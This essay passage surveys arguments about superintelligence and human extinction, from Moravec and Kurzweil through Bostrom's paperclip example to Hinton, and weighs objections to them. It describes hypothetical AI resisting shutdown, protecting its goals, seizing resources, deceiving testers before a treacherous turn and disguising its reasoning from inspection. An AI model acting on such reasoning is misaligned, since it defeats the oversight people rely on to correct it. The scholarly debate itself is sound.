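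Moravec also describes how people might join the machines. A robot surgeon would examine a patient's brain layer by layer, replace each layer with a computer simulation and let the patient check that nothing felt different. At the end, the patient's mind would be running in a machine. Moravec thinks a person is a pattern and survives if the pattern does. Someone who thinks a person is a particular living body would say the surgeon had killed the patient and made a copy.

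Moravec's comparison of machines to children makes succession sound more natural than it is. Most parents hope their children will outlive them, but they don't expect those children to replace everyone else's. Moravec's machines would inherit the Earth from people who never agreed to have such heirs. The case for welcoming them also depends on whether they would be conscious, because if they weren't, human culture would survive with nobody to enjoy it.

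Vinge knew of a milder scenario by Moravec in which people keep the Earth while machines compete ruthlessly elsewhere. People would avoid extinction if the machines stayed off the Earth, but ruthless competitors would have little reason to stay off it unless somebody could force them to.

### Kurzweil's merger

Ray Kurzweil gives dates for the merger he expects between humans and machines. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicts that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a judge talks to a person and a machine by text and tries to tell which is which. He expects tiny robots in the blood vessels of the brain to then connect people's minds to far more powerful computers. He uses "Singularity" to mean a period of change so rapid that it transforms human life irreversibly, and he dates it to 2045. He expects the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion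 times greater than all human intelligence in 2005. He is much more willing than Vinge to say what comes after the Singularity.

Kurzweil repeated both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). While promoting the book, he said that merging with AI would increase people's intelligence a millionfold by 2045.

Kurzweil's main evidence is what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He plots the amount of computing that a fixed sum of money can buy and finds exponential growth since about 1900, through mechanical calculators, vacuum tubes, transistors and microchips. Each technology eventually reaches its limits, but another replaces it. This record is good evidence that computing became cheaper for a century, but much weaker evidence about intelligence, because a faster computer isn't necessarily more intelligent.

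Kurzweil also plots important events in the history of life and technology, and finds that the gaps between them get shorter toward the present. The biologist P. Z. Myers objected that the choice of events produces the pattern. People know the recent past in more detail, so they list the telephone and the personal computer separately but treat millions of years of evolution as a single event. Theodore Modis, a physicist who had compiled some of the same data, argued that growth that looks exponential is usually the first half of an S-shaped curve, which later flattens.

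Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a different objection in 2011. They argued that the more scientists learn about the brain, the more complicated it turns out to be, so each advance takes more effort. They called this a "complexity brake". Kurzweil replied that the design of the brain can't be as complicated as the finished brain, because the genome that specifies it contains relatively little information. Engineers have since made rapid progress in AI without understanding the brain in detail, which weakens the objection and makes Kurzweil's reply less important.

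Kurzweil's date for the singularity, 2045, also has a mathematical problem. An exponential curve has no point at which it suddenly becomes steep, so the year in which it seems to bend depends on the scale of the graph. Kurzweil thinks that the rate of exponential growth is itself increasing, but even that doesn't give an infinite value at any finite date. He therefore has to choose how much change counts as a singularity, and the date partly reflects that choice.

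It is also unclear how far Kurzweil's merger differs from succession. If machine intelligence were a billion times greater than all the human intelligence of 2005, the part that came from human brains would be tiny, and the machines might gain no more from it than a chess program gains from a human partner. Kurzweil would answer that the machines will be human too, because human civilisation will have produced them. This makes humanity's survival almost true by definition, but it may not reassure people who don't want to merge.

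Before he became one of the best-known people to warn of extinction from AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky called the Singularity both good and almost inevitable. Vinge said in 1998 that he was strongly attracted to this view and distrusted it for that reason. He pointed out that many successful ideologies have combined the same two claims, whether or not they were true. His warning also applies to Kurzweil's optimism. Some critics go further and interpret belief in the Singularity as a form of religion.

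### Joy's call to give up the research

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, accepted much of Kurzweil's forecast and was horrified by it. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which *Wired* magazine published in April 2000, he recalls meeting Kurzweil at a conference in 1998 and then reading an early copy of Kurzweil's next book. Joy had assumed that intelligent robots were science fiction, but Kurzweil, whose work he respected, was telling him that they were a near-term possibility.

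One passage in Kurzweil's book especially troubled Joy. It argued that people might come to depend so heavily on machines' decisions that turning the machines off would amount to suicide. Joy then discovered that the writer was Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, who had seriously injured one of Joy's friends. Joy condemned Kaczynski's crimes but thought the argument deserved an answer. The argument closely resembles Butler's in *Erewhon* and doesn't require the machines to want power.

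Joy also quotes Moravec's later remark that biological species almost never survive encounters with superior competitors. Moravec could accept this calmly because he regarded the competitors as humanity's children, but Joy took it as a reason to stop developing them.

Joy's argument covers genetic engineering and nanotechnology as well as robotics. He thinks all three are more dangerous than nuclear weapons in one respect, because their products might be able to copy themselves. A designed virus or a self-copying machine could spread on its own, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons also require rare materials and large installations, but a small group might be able to misuse the new technologies with little more than knowledge. Much of the danger Joy describes therefore comes from people, and a disaster of that kind wouldn't require a machine more intelligent than its makers.

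Joy proposes "relinquishment", meaning that people should stop developing technologies that are too dangerous and limit their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He cites the American decision to give up biological weapons as a precedent. Governments would have to inspect laboratories and companies, and scientists would have to adopt a code of conduct and refuse to work on weapons of mass destruction.

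Kurzweil replied that broad relinquishment would deprive people of cures and other benefits, would require a totalitarian government to enforce it and would drive the research underground, where it would be harder to control. He supported limits only on specific dangerous technologies, such as machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. Like Vinge, he thought a general ban would fail, but he worried much less about what would happen without one.

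John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who studied how people use technology, objected that Joy considered technology apart from the society around it. They noted that public opposition had already slowed the use of genetically modified crops, and that robots that could reproduce were still far from practical. If society can slow a technology without a worldwide police state, disaster is less likely than Joy feared, and some of the restraint he wanted is more practical than Kurzweil and Vinge believed.

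### The dated forecasts in late 2026

Good's forecasts for 1978 and for the twentieth century were wrong. The hardware Moravec forecast arrived early. A supercomputer passed ten trillion calculations a second by 2002, and a graphics card that cost less than 1,000 dollars did so by 2017. Neither could think like a person, so computing power on that scale was not enough by itself. Moravec's forecast that robots with human intelligence would be common runs until 2038, Vinge's range ends in 2030, and Kurzweil's first date is 2029. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 per cent of five-minute Turing tests. This supports Kurzweil's forecast for 2029, but the rules of his bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor require two-hour interviews. Researchers disagree about whether the best current systems equal people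 in general ability. AI companies do use their systems to help build the next ones, as Good expected, but people still direct the work, and the sudden break that Vinge predicted has not clearly happened. It is too early to judge Kurzweil's forecast for 2045.

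## Bostrom's argument that superintelligence could take control

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2014), who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, argues that a machine with greater general intelligence than people could take control of the future, and that humanity could easily die out as a result. He thinks it somewhat likely that machines will surpass people this century. But he mostly leaves dates aside, whereas Vinge and Kurzweil based much of their case on them, and he spends most of the book on what would happen afterwards.

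Ellison's AM hates people and Čapek's Radius wants to be their master, but the machine in Bostrom's argument has neither motive. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, point out that a machine could steer events towards a goal whether or not it was conscious. They quote Yudkowsky's remark that an AI would neither love nor hate you, but "you are made of atoms it can use for something else". Fiction already had dangerous machines without malice, such as the computer in *WarGames*. Bostrom contributed a general argument that many different goals could lead a machine to the same dangerous behaviour.

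### Sparrows and gorillas

The book opens with a fable. Some sparrows, tired of building nests, decide to find an owl chick and raise it to help them. A one-eyed sparrow called Scronkfinkle suggests learning to tame owls first. The flock's elder replies that taming an owl sounds very difficult, so they should start by finding an egg. The flock flies off to look for one. The few sparrows who stay behind find it hard to work out how to tame an owl without one to practise on.

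Bostrom uses the fable to argue for solving the problem of control before building the machine, and to show why people might put that problem off. But the fable gives no reason to think that a superintelligence would be dangerous, because it relies on readers knowing that owls eat sparrows. Owls do so because they evolved as predators, and Bostrom himself warns against assuming that a machine would have an evolved creature's motives.

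Bostrom compares people with gorillas to show how intelligence can bring power. People are physically weaker than gorillas, but their modest advantage in general intelligence led to language, technology and complex societies. The fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves, and Bostrom expects our fate to depend on a superintelligence in the same way. The comparison also shows that the stronger side can do great harm without hostility, since a farmer who clears a forest may have nothing against the gorillas in it.

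However, a single human without tools would not rule a forest full of gorillas. Human power came from large populations that accumulated knowledge over many generations, so the comparison fits a machine only if it can build or take over something similar. Muehlhauser and Bostrom think it could, because people can copy software. If the right programs are harder to invent than fast computers, many cheap computers will already be available to run them when someone writes them. The copies might soon outnumber people and think thousands or millions of times faster. But people have an advantage gorillas never had, because they can influence what their successors want.

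### Any goal with any level of intelligence

Bostrom's argument first requires that superintelligence be possible. Muehlhauser and Bostrom consider the human level of intelligence an evolutionary accident with no special status, far below what physics allows. Bostrom compares this level to a railway station that a train may pass without slowing down. He also cites Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. He admits that forecasters have a poor record on dates, but this does not show that such machines are impossible.

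Bostrom's next premise is the orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defines it as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This skill can serve almost any goal, so a highly intelligent machine might care only about counting grains of sand or calculating the digits of pi. He allows minor exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

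Bostrom disputes the common expectation that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is right and act on it. He uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who did not care about any pain he would feel on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. He may be irrational, but he could still arrange his life very well around this preference. Likewise, if moral understanding takes more than skill at planning, a machine could lack that understanding and still be very powerful.

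Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2022 that the argument for the danger of superintelligence uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that machines will surpass people is about general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. The orthogonality thesis is about skill in choosing means. A machine with general intelligence might reconsider a silly goal, while one with only the narrower skill might never surpass people. Their objection exposes a gap in the argument, but a machine could reflect on its goal without giving it up. It would need a standard to judge the goal by, and its only standard might be the goal itself.

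*Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a philosophy blog post, identifies another assumption, that a machine could have final goals so stable and overwhelming that everything else it does serves them. Few people have such goals, but Bostrom needs only the possibility, and Armstrong argues in *General Purpose Intelligence* that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist in our universe. This conclusion is modest, since Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, not what engineers would find easy. If the thesis is right, a very intelligent machine need not be kind, but the thesis doesn't estimate how often engineers would build an unkind one.

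### Different goals, similar means

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot could be dangerous. Unless its designers prevented it, the robot would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources, because these would help it win more games. He called such tendencies "basic AI drives".

Bostrom developed this idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals would seek similar means. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that pulls at the machine as hunger pulls at a person. People file tax returns to avoid trouble, without any inner urge to do so. He discusses five means that would help with almost any goal:

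- Survival: an agent can usually do more for its goal if it still exists.
- Stable goals: an agent that wants paperclips now has a reason to stop anyone from making it want something else, because its future self would then make fewer paperclips.
- Greater intelligence: better reasoning leads to better plans.
- Better technology: the agent can get more of what it values from the same materials.
- Resources: matter and energy are useful for almost any project, including the defence of what the agent already has.

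Asimov had used the same reasoning in "The Evitable Conflict", where the Machines protect themselves because humanity needs them.

Bostrom qualifies the thesis more than many people do when they repeat it. An agent might change its goals so that partners would trust it to keep a bargain. An agent that could rely on expert advice might not bother to become more intelligent. A program might accept its own deletion if a successor would pursue the same goal. An agent with powerful rivals might lose more than it gained by expanding. The thesis applies most strongly to a machine with far-reaching goals and no serious opposition.

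### How one machine might get so far ahead

A machine with dangerous goals can do limited damage while people are able to stop it. Bostrom's argument therefore also requires a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. Whether the first superintelligence would get one depends largely on how fast it improved. Bostrom writes the rate as

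rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. When the machine does most of the work, optimisation power grows as the machine improves. If recalcitrance stays low, a project might go from human level to superintelligence within days, before a rival six months behind could catch up. If each improvement is much harder to find than the last, the change might take decades and several projects might stay roughly level. The formula can't be used to predict which would happen, because nobody has measured recalcitrance at those levels.

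Bostrom argues that good behaviour in a closed test environment would not show that a machine is safe to release. An unfriendly machine would also behave well, since it would know that good behaviour leads to release. It would reveal its real goals only once people could no longer stop it, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. He adds that by then people might have seen smarter machines cause fewer accidents for decades, and might conclude that the smartest would be the safest.

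A treacherous turn can happen without a plan to deceive from the start. Suppose programmers give a machine the goal of making its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being useful and pleasant. Eventually it works out that implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve this goal more reliably.

The treacherous turn makes Bostrom's hypothesis hard to refute, because a friendly machine and a patient unfriendly one would pass the same tests. A machine's behaviour could still give evidence that it is unsafe, since it might try to deceive people before it was good at it. Bostrom suggests setting traps, such as a fake internet connection that triggers a shutdown if the machine tries to use it. Researchers could also examine the machine's inner workings, though he warns that a sufficiently intelligent machine might expect this and disguise its thinking.

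### The paperclip example

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) had already described a superintelligence whose goal is to make paperclips. In the 2014 version, a factory's owners tell an AI to make as many as possible. It can always make more paperclips with more matter and energy, so it seeks all it can get. People might switch it off, so it has a reason to make them powerless. Human bodies contain usable atoms, and people depend on farmland, air and water that the AI could use for something else. It converts the Earth and then much of the universe into paperclips and paperclip factories, killing everyone even though no step in its plan aims at human death.

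An obvious remedy is to ask for only a million paperclips. Bostrom answers that the machine could never be completely certain that it had made them. Let ε be the probability that it has miscounted, or that some of the paperclips are faulty. Further checking can raise its chance of success by up to ε, and if checking costs it nothing that it values, then

expected gain from more checking > 0,

however small ε becomes. It therefore goes on counting, inspecting and building computers to look for mistakes. The conclusion changes if the machine values anything that checking uses up. With a cost c for each extra round, it stops once the expected gain falls below c. Bostrom accepts that penalties for having too much effect on the world might work, but somebody would have to define "too much effect" in a way that a superintelligence could not get round.

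Other goals fail because the machine satisfies the goal's wording but not the intention behind it, which Bostrom calls perverse instantiation. For example, a machine told to make people smile paralyses their faces into permanent smiles. It may understand that nobody wanted this, but its goal is to produce smiles, not to do what its programmers meant, so it uses that understanding only to predict and manage the programmers.

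Chen (2014) reports in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* that Bostrom devised the example to expose how people imagine a superintelligence as a particularly clever human. The example does that well, but it is much weaker as a forecast because it assumes that somebody wrote down a single goal for the machine in advance and that nothing else in the machine's mind restrains that goal.

### How the premises combine

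| Premise | Kind of claim | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is possible | Empirical | Whether engineers can build it, and when |
| Any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal | Conceptual | Which goals real methods of building AI produce |
| Agents with different goals seek similar means | Conceptual for ideal planners, empirical for real systems | Whether real systems pursue distant goals so consistently |
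| The first superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage | Empirical | How fast it improves, and how well others respond |
| Its makers fail to give it safe goals | Empirical | How hard the task is, and how much time they have |

Bostrom needs all five for his main scenario. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, quotes Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, who objects that doomsday stories involve a long series of ifs and that a failure at any point would prevent the disaster. For illustration only, suppose that each premise has a probability of 0.8 and that they are independent. The probability of all five is then

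0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

Someone could therefore find every step likely and still think the conclusion unlikely. But the steps are probably not independent. A machine that improved very quickly would be more likely to gain a decisive advantage and would leave its makers less time to correct its goals. If the probability of the first step is 0.8, and that of each later step is 0.95 once the earlier ones have happened, the probability of the conclusion is about 0.65.

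There may also be more than one route to disaster. For example, many AI systems might gradually take over the economy without any one of them gaining a decisive advantage. Suppose two routes both require superintelligence, which has a probability of 0.8, and each route then requires four independent steps of its own, each also with a probability of 0.8. The probability that at least one route leads to disaster is about 0.52. Shermer is right that every extra condition lowers the probability of a particular story, but the probability of disaster by any route can still be much higher.

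### Whether intelligence brings a wish to dominate

The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that these fears project the psychology of a dominant male onto intelligence. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he argues that people confuse intelligence with motivation because evolution gave humans both. He also finds the paperclip story self-refuting because it assumes that engineers clever enough to build a superintelligence would foolishly give it control of the world without testing it, and that a machine able to master any problem would misunderstand a simple request.

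The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun made a similar argument in "Don't Fear the Terminator", published in *Scientific American* in 2019. Animals evolved to survive and compete, and in social species such as ours, dominance could help an individual reproduce. AI did not evolve this way, so Zador and LeCun see no reason for it to develop a survival instinct or an impulse to dominate.

This is a good objection to Skynet, and to Susan Calvin's belief that a robot must resent its inferior masters. Bostrom agrees with its central point, since his orthogonality thesis also separates intelligence from motivation. But he argues from instrumental convergence that a machine can have a reason to keep itself running and to control other agents even if it places no value on survival or power.

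In an online debate in 2019, the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied to LeCun and Zador with the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee and a person who might switch it off on the way. If success is worth 1 and q is the probability that the person switches the robot off, the robot's expected value is 1 − q if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it disables the person first. The robot therefore does better by disabling the person whenever q is greater than zero, even though it has no survival instinct.

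LeCun answered that designers would add a term to the goal to prevent this. He is right in the simple model, because with a penalty of c for harming anyone, the robot attacks only if q is greater than c, so a large enough penalty keeps the person safe. He disagrees with Russell and Bostrom about whether designers can do the same for a much more capable machine. A penalty covers only the harms that somebody thought to describe, and the machine might find others. LeCun expects engineers to find and correct such mistakes as they build more capable systems, as they have done with other technologies, while Russell and Bostrom fear a mistake that leaves nobody able to correct it.

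In a paper on "instrumental divergence", the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow considered agents with randomly chosen desires. He found that they do tend to favour some kinds of choice, such as those that leave them more options later, but that this tendency is too weak to establish that a superintelligence would probably seek to disempower humanity. The drawbacks of a useful means can outweigh its benefits, and an agent whose desires concern only the next few minutes may have little use for world domination.

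Pinker objects that a superintelligent machine wouldn't be foolish enough to misunderstand a request, but Bostrom describes a machine that understands what people meant and doesn't have the goal of doing it. Pinker's other objection, that engineers wouldn't be foolish enough to give such a machine control without testing it, is stronger because it concerns what people would do. Bostrom answers that competition would tempt engineers to hurry, and that good test results could mislead even careful people.

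### Yudkowsky, Soares and their critics

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. They want an international agreement to stop attempts to build one. They are much more confident than Bostrom, who called existential catastrophe a plausible default outcome and told readers that many of his points were probably wrong.

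Yudkowsky and Soares also update the premise about safe goals. In Bostrom's examples, programmers write down a goal and the machine takes it literally. Engineers instead build today's leading systems by adjusting billions of numbers in a neural network until its behaviour improves, and nobody can tell what its goals are by looking at those numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such systems as grown rather than crafted. They compare training with evolution, which selected humans for reproducing but produced creatures that enjoy artificial sweeteners and use contraception. They argue that training an AI to be helpful may similarly give it strange desires that lead to helpful behaviour only during training.

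The philosopher William MacAskill criticised this comparison in September 2025. Evolution has no foresight and never tried to make people care about reproduction for its own sake, whereas developers can choose the training data, test a system in many artificial situations and retrain it when they dislike the results. The comparison shows that a selection process can produce goals that differ from what it selects for, but not that this will happen despite developers' efforts to prevent it, or that the difference will be large enough to kill everyone.

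Clara Collier, reviewing the book in *Asterisk* magazine, found that it did too little to justify its assumption of a sudden leap in AI. If AI improves gradually, people can learn from the failures of weaker systems. Its authors can partly reply that, however gradual the progress, people must at some point rely on safety methods for the first time against a system capable of killing them, and methods that worked on weaker systems may fail then. But the smaller the step between the last safe system and the first dangerous one, the more useful the earlier lessons should be.

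Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject more of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish a system's abilities from its power over the world, and think society can limit its power even as its abilities grow. They also doubt that any company would give important work to a system that interpreted its instructions as the paperclip machine does, because such a system would already have failed at smaller tasks. This objection works better against a machine that crudely misunderstands its instructions than against the treacherous turn, in which the machine deliberately does the smaller tasks well.

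In January 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, objected in *The Adolescence of Technology* to treating an abstract argument about incentives as proof that AI will seek power. He argued that real systems have shown more varied and human-like motivations than a machine with one narrow goal would. He still considered the danger serious enough to need precautions. Amodei has more contact with these systems than most philosophers do, though his company also profits from building them.

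Much therefore depends on whether training produces an agent that plans consistently for long-term goals, and whether researchers could detect those goals before the agent could resist the researchers. The orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence do not settle either question.

### Warnings against reasoning from stories

Bostrom and Yudkowsky warned early on that fiction distorts people's judgement of these dangers. Bostrom's 2002 paper "Existential Risks" described a "good-story bias". People find a future more plausible if films and novels have made it familiar, so they probably overestimate the chance of events that make good stories. Bostrom remarked that films rarely show humanity suddenly dying out, without warning and without anyone to replace it.

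This bias might lead people to overestimate the chance of a war against robots and underestimate the chance of a quick extinction with no battle. It could also make them too hopeful, since fictional heroes usually win.

In a 2007 essay on "generalization from fictional evidence", Yudkowsky complained that discussions of AI often began with *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's laws. An author chooses every event in a story, often because it is exciting, so the story provides no observations from which to generalise. He also thought a film could mislead people who knew it was fiction. If they start from *The Terminator* and correct for its exaggerations, the film still determines which possibilities they consider.

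Bostrom begins his book with a fable about sparrows, and Yudkowsky and Soares include a long scenario about an AI called Sable that escapes and destroys humanity. They present its details as an illustration, not a forecast. But a story may not illustrate its point clearly. A member of the online *Superintelligence reading group* gave the sparrow fable to several acquaintances and told them the book's title. Most of them thought it was about the futility of bending nature to human wishes. This was a very informal test, but it suggests that the fable is clearest to people who already know the argument.

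Some critics think Bostrom's argument retells an old story. In *Artificial Stupidity*, the literary scholar Michael Falk (2020) includes him among writers with "Frankenstein Syndrome", the fear that AI will become superhuman and escape human control. Falk argues that this fear distracts people from the harm that stupid machines already do. But the age of a fear doesn't show whether it is justified. The paperclip machine is also less like Frankenstein's creature than like Talus, one of Falk's own examples of stupidity. Talus, an iron man in Edmund Spenser's poem *The Faerie Queene*, punishes wrongdoers so single-mindedly that others have to stop him from destroying a city. Bostrom's machine is just as single-minded, but nobody can stop it.

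### Bostrom's work since *Superintelligence*

In an interview called *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom says he wanted *Superintelligence* to draw attention to the risk and to help people find specific research projects. He has since written more about what people might gain. *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers a future in which machines are safe, society is fair and nobody needs to work. Bostrom asks what would give people's lives purpose if machines could do everything better, including tasks that people now do for their own sake or for their families. His suggestions include pleasure, the appreciation of beauty and purposes that people set for themselves, as they do in games. Underhill has the same problem at the end of "With Folded Hands", but the humanoids forbid most of these solutions.

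Bostrom's working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares the risk of building superintelligence with the risk of doing without it. He likens the decision to dangerous surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, because everyone now alive will eventually die of something. In his simplest calculation, people have about 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence cured ageing and disease, they might live about 1,400 years. Building it would then raise their expected lifespan as long as the probability of catastrophe was below

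1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.97.

This compares building superintelligence with never building it, so it doesn't argue against a delay that would make it safer. Bostrom examines delay separately, and under many assumptions he favours moving quickly until the technology is nearly ready, then pausing briefly before full use. He also deliberately considers only the interests of people who already exist. Anyone who also values future generations would count extinction as a much greater loss and accept only a much smaller risk of it.

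## Warnings by scientists from Turing to Hinton

Readers can check Bostrom's argument step by step without knowing who wrote it. A scientist's warning is a form of testimony, because most of the public hears only a conclusion and a famous name. Its value therefore depends more on what the speaker has been able to learn. Experience building AI systems is more useful for judging their progress than for judging their effects on society.

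### Turing's two talks

Alan Turing set out the theory of the general-purpose computer in 1936 and helped to design early machines after the war. In May 1951 he asked on BBC radio where people would be if a machine could think more intelligently than they do. Even if they kept it subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", he thought they would feel greatly humbled. He called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote" and said that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

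Turing gave the talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951) on a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester, though *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* lists it simply as a lecture. He mainly wanted to refute the claim that nobody can make a machine to think for them, and he proposed that a fairly simple machine could become intelligent by learning from experience. He then assumed "for the sake of argument" that such machines were possible. He expected them to outstrip people soon after they began to think, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Butler's *Erewhon*.

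Turing's conclusion is conditional, and he leaves out a step. Machines that think better than people will take control only if control helps them reach some goal, or if people hand it over. Butler had explained how people might hand it over, and Turing seems to rely on that explanation.

Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, argues that Turing was being ironic but had a serious purpose. Turing was mocking intellectuals who would sacrifice independent thought to keep their power, and in the second talk he teases them for fearing that machines will take their jobs. Gonçalves thinks Turing did believe in the machines, but hoped they would spread power more widely. If so, the line about machines taking control is partly a joke on people in authority and poor evidence that Turing expected a catastrophe. Turing was also reasoning from theory, because no computer in 1951 could do anything like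 what he described.

### Wiener on speed and purpose

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) described machines that already learned. Draughts programs reviewed their past games and adjusted the weight they gave to factors such as the number and mobility of the pieces. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, they could beat the people who had programmed them. Wiener thought this refuted the popular belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what people put in. Many people had used that belief to dismiss Butler.

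Wiener attributes the danger more to machines' speed than to superior intelligence. People may be able to understand everything a machine does, but only long after it has finished. He compares them to a patient whose muscles work but who falls over because he can't feel where his limbs are. Likewise, an off switch doesn't help people who find out too late that they need it.

Wiener's example is a factory told to make as many bottles as possible. Its unsold stock bankrupts the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener writes that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they "had better be quite sure" that its purpose is the one they really desire. Bostrom's paperclip factory has the same fault on a much larger scale, but Wiener's version is easier to believe because it requires only a fast machine and an inattentive owner.

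He applied the same reasoning to nuclear war. A learning machine could not practise on real nuclear wars, so its makers would have to train it on war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points but sacrifice the nation's survival.

Wiener is less convincing when he compares machines with slaves. He says that owners want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but cannot have both completely. Like Susan Calvin's belief that robots must resent their masters, the comparison assumes that a machine has wishes of its own.

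Wiener's friends who worked on chess programs expected one to play at master level within 10 to 25 years, but Wiener declined to predict because he was no expert on chess. A program called Belle reached master strength in 1983, within his friends' range. They were forecasting a narrow technical result in their own field, which is much easier than forecasting how machines will affect society.

### Hawking's warning

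The physicist Stephen Hawking had far less technical experience of AI. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reports that in December 2014 he said full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He was answering a question about new software that helped him speak by predicting his next word. He expected advanced AI to redesign itself faster and faster, and thought people could not compete because biological evolution is slow.

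Hawking was describing Good's intelligence explosion, and his research had no bearing on whether it would happen. Earlier in 2014 he had published a similar warning with two other physicists, Frank Wilczek and Max Tegmark, and with Stuart Russell, the only AI researcher of the four. Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, told the BBC that he expected people to stay in charge for "a decently long time". Carpenter knew more about software than Hawking, but building a chatbot had taught him little about superintelligence either.

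*Mocking AI Panic* points out that Butler, Turing and Hawking all wrote or spoke of machines that would "supersede" people. Turing and Wiener cited Butler, Good had worked with Turing, and Hawking repeated Good's argument. Their similar warnings are therefore weaker evidence than if each had reached the idea independently.

### Why Hinton changed his mind

Hinton has better grounds for an opinion. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Steven Bartlett (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2025), he recalls that few people once believed anyone could make artificial neural networks work. Hinton was one of the few who did, and these networks now underlie the leading AI systems. Google bought his company in 2013, and he worked there until May 2023, when he resigned to discuss the dangers of AI without having to consider Google's business.

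In 2023, Hinton told several news organisations that he had "suddenly switched" his view of whether machines would become more intelligent than people, and now thought they were very close (Taylor 2023, *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’*). He partly regretted his life's work, but consoled himself that somebody else would have done it. Wiener had felt something similar about cybernetics, writing that its founders could not suppress it and could only hand it to "the world of Belsen and Hiroshima" (reprinted in Radical Notes, *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*).

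Hinton changed his mind after comparing digital computers with analogue ones, which work more like brains. According to CTV News' *Job losses and killer robots* (2024), he found that analogue computers could use less energy, but that machines which started out the same became more and more different as they learned. Digital computers can run many exact copies of one neural network. The network's knowledge is in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. Suppose that n copies start with the same weights, w, and study different data, and that copy number i works out that its weights should change by Δᵢ. Every copy can then adopt the new weights

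w + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ)/n

and benefit from data that only the others have seen. Hinton compares this to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever one of them learns. People have to put their knowledge into words, and the listener still has to work out what the words mean.

Hinton's argument is within his field, and it helps explain how a chatbot can know more facts than any person. He goes too far when he says that copies of a neural network share knowledge instantly. The copies that serve the public usually have fixed weights, so they pool what they learn only when the company trains the network again. The argument also concerns how intelligent machines may become, and it doesn't show what goals they will have.

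Hinton has since described AI systems as new "beings". In *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejected this, saying that language models produce "interactive fiction" that imitates the words of real beings. Hinton also believes that some existing systems may be conscious. The researchers Anil Seth, Ned Block and Giulio Tononi denied this in *Nature* in October 2026. Lichtenberg thinks much of the urgency disappears if Hinton is wrong about consciousness, but in Bostrom's argument the danger does not depend on it.

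Hinton's forecasting record is mixed. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025 American hospitals were still short of radiologists. Software had become good at reading many kinds of scan, but radiologists also advise other doctors and carry out procedures, and hospitals were slow to rely on programs alone. Hinton later said that he had spoken too broadly. He had judged the technology much better than he judged the institutions that would use it, and forecasting an AI takeover requires judging both.

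### Survival and control as subgoals

Hinton's account of how machines might seek power has also changed. In May 2023 he described a "nightmare scenario" in which a bad actor such as Vladimir Putin allowed robots to create their own subgoals, and the robots decided that they needed more power. A subgoal is a step towards another goal, as getting to the airport is a step towards a holiday abroad.

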